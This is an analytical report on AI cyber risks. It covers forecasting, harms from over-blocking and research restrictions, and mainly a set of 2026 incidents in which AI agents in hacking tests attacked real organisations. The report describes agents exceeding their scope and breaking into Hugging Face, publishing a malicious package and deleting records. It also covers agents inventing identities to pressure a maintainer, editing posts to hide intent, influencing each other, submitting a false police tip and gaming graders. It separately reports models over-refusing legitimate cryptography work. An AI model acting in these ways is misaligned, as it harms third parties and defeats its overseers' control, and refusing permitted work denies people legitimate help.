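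Missed forecasts help show how far to trust the people who plan for these risks. The experts in GovAI's survey, for example, seem to have expected AI to produce elite exploits several years later than it did. A fair count would also include overestimates of risk, such as the 1980s fear that public encryption code would help Soviet hackers. It would also have to allow for Merton's self-defeating predictions, since a warning that gets everyone to install a patch will look like a false alarm.

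Specialists have so far predicted kinds of harm better than their timing. Brundage and colleagues, the NCSC and OpenAI each described a kind of harm before it occurred. These forecasts are a small and favourable selection, but they suggest that planners should worry more about known dangers arriving sooner than expected than about dangers nobody has imagined.

### Imagining harms on purpose

Another way to look for gaps in a list of risks is to ask many people to think of new risks. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a contest the company ran as part of its work on unknown unknowns. OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, potential damage and clarity. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and interfering with patients' doses of medicine.

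About 70% of entrants emphasised using AI to persuade people, which was already on OpenAI's list. None of the nine winning titles that OpenAI published describes an AI system attacking anyone without orders. This is partly because OpenAI had asked for ideas about catastrophic misuse, which directed attention to malicious people.

Comparing lists of risks made by separate groups can give a rough estimate of how many risks they have all missed. Suppose one team names 20 risks and another names 25, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 25, or 40%. If its 20 risks are also 40% of all the risks there are, the total is 50. Together the teams have named 35, which leaves about 15 that neither has thought of.

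This method assumes that the teams think independently, but the contest suggests that people don't. When everyone thinks of persuasion, the lists overlap too much and the estimate of what is missing is too low. It helps to include people from different backgrounds and to ask about different routes to harm. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on how AI systems might attack their host computers fifth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. A contest on misuse would tend to miss this topic because it concerns the systems themselves.

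In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry argued that even very smart people would never think of some unknown unknowns in advance, and that developers discover them only by releasing models carefully and watching what people do. This approach is reasonable if the first examples of a harm are small and reversible, but it is a bad way to learn about a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

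### Whether unknown harms could justify any restriction

No observation could refute the claim that some harm exists that nobody has thought of. If that claim alone justified restricting AI, it would justify any restriction on anything. This objection is correct about the claim by itself, and it also applies to the row in OpenAI's sample scorecard, since no test result could have shown that the rating was wrong.

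An estimated rate, by contrast, can turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone claims that 10% of serious incidents will be of kinds missing from a list that a developer has already published. If 40 incidents follow and all of them are of kinds on the list, that is evidence against the claim, because a true rate of 10% would produce that result only about 1.5% of the time. For the test to be fair, someone other than the developer and its critics should decide whether each incident fits the list.

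Even a good estimate is not enough to decide which restriction to adopt. Withholding a model can also cause unforeseen harm, since a defender might have used it to find a flaw that now goes undiscovered. Because both release and withholding carry unknown harms, those harms favour caution mainly when one choice is harder to undo than the other. A developer can release a withheld model later, but it cannot take back open weights. Waiting also has drawbacks, and it makes sense only if someone uses the time to learn something.

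Precautions that help against many harms at once, such as backups, containment and monitoring, are easier to justify, though even these can cost too much. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, which would be $10 million on a $50 million run. If monitoring halved a 5% chance of a $1 billion incident, it would save $25 million on average, but if the chance were only 1%, it would save $5 million, half of what it cost.

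Supporters of a ban on a particular model should be able to describe at least one path from the model to a serious harm, as Halstead and Righetti did for worms, so that others can check the steps. A temporary restriction can reasonably require less, provided that it expires unless someone finds such a path.

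## When AI systems attack without being asked

An AI model can cause serious harm even when nobody wants it to. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that their AI agents had attacked people and companies that nobody had told them to attack. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests and had been told to attack other targets. These cases are the best evidence so far about propensity, or how likely a system is to use a capability unasked. They are unusually well documented because agents write out much of their reasoning as they work, and the testers keep the records.

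### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

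Many of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve. They had found a shortcut to the answers but expected an automatic grader to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused. None alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

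According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

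Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. The company set the period for their inquiry, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators acknowledge that it may have made mistakes or even lied in its analysis. That possibility matters most for their findings about motives. An automated analysis labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the grader, and 21 as wishing to help other agents, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels.

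### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen computers installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abandon its task.

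Anthropic changed its explanation between the two disclosures. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could reach was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

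### AISI's July incident

AI agents also acted outside the scope of tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an older one, in which seven models made 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

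Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

In the worst sequence, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might follow.

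AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the team stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

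### A health portal and a police website

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

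On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If detectives had believed the tip, they might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person, even though a false tip is not a break-in.

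The delays varied widely:

| Incident | When it happened | When the victims or the public learned of the AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Found in August, published in September |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | June | September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later |
| Main attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20–21 July |
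| AISI's incident | 25–28 July | 4 August |

A long delay in disclosing an incident can mean that an organisation kept quiet or that it had not noticed. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records, and found it in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data, and did not yet know that its own agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face again, about login details it had found in its own investigation.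 OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### Why the agents did it

Impossible tasks played a part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. This may be partly because an agent that cannot finish a task keeps running and has longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

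But difficulty alone does not explain the behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though agents also went out of scope when they had the instructions they needed. Mythos 5 went out of scope much more often than Sol in the same experiment, so the model seems to matter as well as the task.

Vague instructions explain some cases better than others. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, so a clearer prompt might have prevented that incident. A clearer prompt would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the ExploitGym instructions already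 restricted each agent to one particular vulnerability, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

The models may also have thought that their targets were imaginary. If so, good evidence that a target is real should make them stop. Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the work that had led up to them, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's stated belief that its targets were imaginary therefore seems to have depended on the task at least as much as on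 the evidence.

Anthropic's research model ended its attack as soon as it concluded that its targets were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking. AISI's evidence is mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently thought the developers there were part of the test. This explanation fails almost completely at Hugging Face, where Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

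Training may explain why the models were so persistent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, even if it was a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI found cases of this. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common.

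This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may simply get better at finding things to probe. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward shortcuts in only one, and then give both an impossible task. Anthropic's evidence points less clearly to training. The company found selective reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training on good behaviour did reduce such reasoning in a separate test.

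OpenAI's investigators could not settle the matter because their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

Agents at OpenAI also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems, then continued after another agent posted an order to go ahead. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, so this kind of attack does not require a group, though having a group made the attack on Hugging Face much larger.

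Several of these causes probably worked together. Training could have made the models persistent, impossible tasks could have pushed them towards forbidden methods, and poor isolation let them reach real victims. The least supported general explanation is that the models believed they were in a fictional setting.

### Whether the tests were too unusual to matter

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all turned off safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI notes that the versions it tested are not commercially available. OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks and long-running agents that messaged each other.

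OpenAI has evidence for this view. When it ran ExploitGym tasks with the scaffold and standing instructions of its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents. If 5% of runs went wrong in a test and 0.05% did so with the product's protections, a million similar runs would produce 500 incidents. The real rate should be far lower, because most ordinary work gives an agent much less reason to attack anyone. But someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out all of these protections, and some of the cases in Anthropic's October report came from internal use rather than tests.

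The rate of such behaviour depends on what one counts. Anthropic's larger search picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and 7 of the runs it covered belonged to the four incidents, or about one in 1.3 million. In the first search, which covered only hacking tests, the figure was 6 in 141,000, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, using a task whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but they may indicate fairly well what Mythos 5 does when it is stuck on a hacking task and can reach outside systems.

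It is unclear how much newer models have improved. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would treat a real company.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across its alignment tests as a whole. But in simulations that AISI published on 28 September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right if Astra breaks fewer rules in general but carries out these attacks more often. OpenAI had already added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

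*Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review by Siddik (2026), compares the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that they do not establish a common technical cause or how often such incidents recur. The later reports have done more to explain the causes than to measure how often the incidents recur.

### Who had seen it coming

Researchers had described this kind of behaviour before the summer. Anthropic had found models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. In April 2026 it wrote in a risk report that it had seen Claude Mythos Preview willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task. On 21 July AISI published its findings on cheating, including an agent's attempt to reach AISI's own test systems. The first out-of-scope action in AISI's July incident happened four days later.

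AISI nevertheless writes that it did not anticipate agents using internet access to target real people. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws lessons about both oversight and the model's behaviour.

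Anthropic says it did not foresee its incidents from its pre-release testing either. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Both organisations knew about the tendency but had not expected it to cause this much trouble in their own tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several more specific warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating and using the same internal system to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked that system offline. OpenAI repaired it and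 resumed the tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Some staff therefore had good reason to expect trouble, but the company did not act on what they knew. OpenAI's later review also found that agents in training had used Hugging Face accounts that did not belong to them in May, though the company has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

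The Medicare breach came in June, after OpenAI staff had first seen an agent get onto the internet without permission but before any public disclosure. OpenAI had some warning that its agents might stray from their tasks, but the Australian government had little reason to expect an agent on its portal. The false police tip looks harder to anticipate. A developer could have foreseen that an agent might submit forms on real websites, but the earlier warnings did not involve agents inventing evidence about murders.

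Even specialists found the scale of the Hugging Face attack hard to believe. One of the three investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The June alert is probably better evidence for the state than any general forecast, because it concerned the same benchmark and came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and that the agents then got out through one that nobody had known about. That answer would be stronger if OpenAI had not been testing how well the agents could break into software.

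## Harms that come from the response to AI hacking

Efforts to protect against AI hacking can cause harm even when no attack takes place. A developer that blocks dangerous requests turns away some security researchers, and someone who reports a thousand real flaws may exhaust the volunteers who have to fix them. These responses may still prevent more harm than they cause.

The evidence for these harms varies. A harm is documented if someone has recorded it, plausible if the mechanism makes sense but there is no good measure of the result, and speculative if it depends on a step that has not happened yet.

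### Volunteers and the flood of bug reports

Much of the world's software relies on code that a few volunteers maintain in their spare time. AI has made it very easy to write reports of flaws in this code, but a volunteer still has to read each report, try to reproduce the flaw, and then fix it or dismiss the report.

Some projects pay for reports of real flaws, which makes the imbalance worse. It pays to send a report whenever:

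chance of acceptance × reward > cost of writing the report

If a bug bounty pays $500 and a report has a 1% chance of being accepted, sending one earns $5 on average, and an AI system may be able to write it for a few cents. If each report takes an hour to check, maintainers spend an average of a hundred hours checking reports for each real flaw they find.

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports to remove the incentive to submit invalid ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Volunteers therefore had to check more than three times as many reports for each real flaw. But ending the rewards also means honest researchers no longer get paid.

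Accurate reports can overwhelm a project too. Judging by its dashboard figures, Anthropic sent open-source projects about 150 reports a week between 22 May and 2 November and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that rate of known patches, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The extra work that reports of AI-found flaws create for maintainers is documented, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Tired volunteers may plausibly abandon projects or overlook a dangerous flaw among hundreds of minor ones, but this is harder to show. For serious flaws, not reporting them would probably be worse, since attackers with similar tools may find them too. Senders could reduce the burden by reporting the worst flaws first and including a tested patch, though maintainers would still have to check it.

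### Closing the source code

An organisation that fears AI bug-finders may stop publishing its source code. This can help, especially if the software runs only on the organisation's own servers, where attackers cannot get a copy to examine.

Keeping source code secret protects software less when customers install it themselves. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that language models can turn a compiled program back into source code. GPT-6 Astra's high score on SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, also suggests that secrecy offers limited protection. Old copies of code that was already published will also remain available.

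Closing the code also keeps out people who would have found flaws and reported them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 500, attackers can use only 250 of theirs, because defenders have found the other 250. If closing the code means that attackers find 400 and defenders find 300, attackers can use 400 × (1 − 300/1,000), or 280, so the program is slightly less safe. If attackers find only 200 and defenders still find 300, attackers can use 140.

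Closing source code could plausibly do more harm than good, depending on how much it slows attackers compared with defenders. The case for secrecy is stronger for hacking tools because, as Happe and colleagues note, publishing a tool's code helps malicious users remove its safeguards.

### Who gets the strongest defensive tools

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Yet OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's strongest cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This limit probably shut out most small hospitals.

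Restricting who can use a model gives vetted defenders a head start, and a hospital without access still benefits when a software maker with access patches its products. Exclusion probably hurts small software makers and security companies more, because they could have used the tools themselves.

Governments can also exclude people because of their nationality, as the US export-control directive of June 2026 did. Riegler and colleagues report that the government restored access after about three weeks, on conditions that included reporting malicious activity. A defender abroad could not regain access sooner by proving good intentions.

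Unequal access to defensive tools is documented. Some organisations will plausibly suffer break-ins that better tools would have prevented, but this is hard to prove in any particular case because the victim might not have installed the patch even with those tools.

### Security researchers whom safeguards block

A filter can be fairly accurate and still block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 hacking-related requests come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It would block 900 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones.

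A strict filter is well worth its drawbacks if the malicious requests it blocks would have led to serious break-ins, but not if most of the attackers switch to an open-weight model. The right strictness therefore depends on how much the filtered model would help attackers beyond what they can get elsewhere. A filter that made sense when only one company had a capability may make less sense a year later if other models have it too.

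Current safeguards are strict. Those on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked nearly all of Anthropic's simulated attack tasks, even for users approved for defensive work. The tasks were attacks, so blocking them was not necessarily a mistake, but defenders run similar attacks to test their own networks.

Governments made a similar mistake in 2013, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues write that the controls hindered researchers who shared vulnerabilities across borders or took part in international reward schemes. After researchers and companies protested between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and its scope was narrowed. Researchers could object to the rule because it was public, but a model's refusals are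 harder to challenge when the developer does not explain where the limits are.

The newest complaints come from cryptographers, who design and test ways to protect information. Grubbs (2026) writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that leading models now refuse to help colleagues with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. The report is second-hand, but it is easy to see why this would happen, since cryptographers normally test a design by trying to break it. There is therefore some documented over-blocking, but no record of how much useful work it has prevented.

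### The dispute over cryptography research

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. Two common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets widely used post-quantum standards.

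AI began to help test these systems in 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to improve an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital messages. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so exposing the weakness did little harm. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because so many new designs were under review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

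On 30 November Anthropic published further findings, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum systems. The findings posed little practical danger, because an attacker would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources to threaten systems in use (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they reported to the US government but did not publish. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed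 "no immediate threat".

The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted each company to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

Later accounts conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Some kind of request seems likely, since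 several news organisations reported one, but its terms remain disputed.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering broader restrictions. AI companies might have to get security clearances for staff doing sensitive cryptography work and limit how far customers can search cryptographic algorithms for flaws. The NSA might also see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

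### The joint statement and the case against slowing research

In their joint statement, published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

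The statement announced no pause. The companies defended their research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are doing similar work. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

In an article, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies but opposes slowing research into breaking cryptographic systems. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because no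 country or small group of laboratories can keep mathematical discoveries to itself.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Goldwasser's second argument does not fully address this concern. China might eventually make the same discoveries by itself, but it could get them years earlier by stealing them.

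Whether a delay helps depends on what it protects. By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca, data is at risk if:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the move to safe encryption will take, and z is how many years remain before someone can break the old encryption. Medical records may need 20 years of secrecy. If the move takes two years and a break is five years away, a pause that postpones the break by one year makes little difference, because x + y is 22 and z rises only from five to six.

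A bank login may need to stay secret only for minutes, so x is close to zero. If the move to safe encryption takes two years and a break is 18 months away, a one-year pause would protect such logins throughout the move, but only if companies kept working on it during the pause. Moving faster protects new data of both kinds. Neither a pause nor a faster move protects data that an adversary has already collected.

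The research also led the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and an earlier pause might have prevented this. This seems a good reason to continue the research under tight security and delay publishing dangerous details, rather than stop it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, likewise argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think research controls would hurt national security.

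Several participants have interests of their own. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and AI companies want to keep doing research. The NSA's code-breakers could benefit from seeing a flaw before its victims know about it, which is one concern about the first-look proposal.

Secrecy about AI cryptography research has already caused harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that RSA was completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Faisal reports that the warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets. More detail might have calmed people, but it could also have shown attackers where to look for weaknesses.

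Restrictions could plausibly slow the public testing of new encryption. Grubbs fears they would let the NSA suppress independent cryptography research, which he says it has tried to do at various times over the past half-century. This fear is speculative while the proposals remain unsettled.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

After a serious attack, identifying who was responsible helps governments warn other targets and impose sanctions on the right people. If they blame the wrong party, they could punish the innocent or, in the worst case, contribute to a war.

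AI agents make mistaken attribution more likely. Happe and colleagues write that an agent's actions vary and are hard to explain even afterwards, which complicates attribution. The tools and habits that distinguish one group from another also become less reliable clues, because many attackers can use the same agent scaffold. An autonomous attack on Thailand's finance ministry, for example, used an open-source scaffold.

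Suppose that investigators initially see a 10% chance that a particular group is responsible, and then find traces of a tool that the group uses in 80% of its attacks. If other attackers use the tool in only 2% of theirs, the chance rises to:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 82%

If other attackers use the tool in 40% of their attacks, the chance that the group is responsible rises only to 18%, so an investigator who treats the tool as the group's signature would usually blame the wrong people. A model's country of origin is even weaker evidence, since people anywhere can use American or Chinese models.

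Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it, and in AISI's July incident an agent invented identities that could have sent investigators looking for people who did not exist. Delays and confusion about who is responsible are therefore documented. A false public accusation is a plausible result, but military retaliation against the wrong state is speculative.

Developers can help by keeping records of what their agents do, but that does not help when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately. Governments can wait for several independent kinds of evidence before naming a culprit, but if they wait too long, the real attacker stays free to strike again.

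### Civilians who run AI agents in a war

An army that identifies the person who launched an agent must still determine how it may respond. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers to join a hacking force, the IT Army of Ukraine. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) reports that the force's channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Volunteers can quickly strengthen a country under attack, but this force has repeatedly targeted Russian banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services.

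The laws of war protect civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, published in 2009, sets three conditions for direct participation:

- The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects.
- The act directly causes that harm.
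- The person designed the act to support one side against another.

The second condition is the difficult one. An act meets it if it causes the harm in a single step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. Someone who helps guide a drone strike therefore takes a direct part, while someone who designs or finances weapons usually does not, even if the attack could not have happened without that work.

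Saito and colleagues compare three volunteers. The first uses a language model to help write an attack script and then launches it. The second approves every step an agent proposes. Both fit the existing rules because a person decides on each harmful act. The third gives a group of agents a broad goal and lets them choose the methods. The paper argues that the rules would treat this volunteer like a weapons designer, even though the volunteer started the attack.

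One objection is that the guidance counts laying a mine as direct participation, even though the mine does its damage after the person who laid it has left. The paper answers that the person who lays a mine has already fixed what it will do, whereas the agents make important decisions later. That answer is convincing when the goal is as vague as disrupting an enemy's military. But if the volunteer tells the agents to disable a particular radar station, launching them looks much more like laying a mine.

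It is also unclear when the volunteer's participation would end. If an agent runs for weeks after a few minutes of set-up, the volunteer might lose protection from military attack for those few minutes or for the whole period. A volunteer who kept that protection could still face criminal charges.

Civilian hacking in wartime is documented, and the legal gap is plausible, though other lawyers may read the guidance differently. The idea that an army would kill someone for launching an agent is speculative. The rule is meant to limit such violence, because each side has more reason to spare the other's civilians if both agree on who counts as a civilian. Records of what a person told an agent to do would make these cases easier to judge, but Saito and colleagues found that existing technical tools for governing AI do not record how much the person decided in advance.

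## How these risks differ from deepfakes, privacy breaches and copyright disputes

Regulators and researchers often treat AI hacking separately from deepfakes, privacy breaches and copyright disputes. They could give five reasons. Hacking targets a working system, whereas the other harms involve a person's likeness, data or creative work. One attack can disrupt many services at once. The damage may also be harder to undo, the victims harder to identify and compensate, and the harm harder to describe in advance. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and one is an argument against treating hacking separately.

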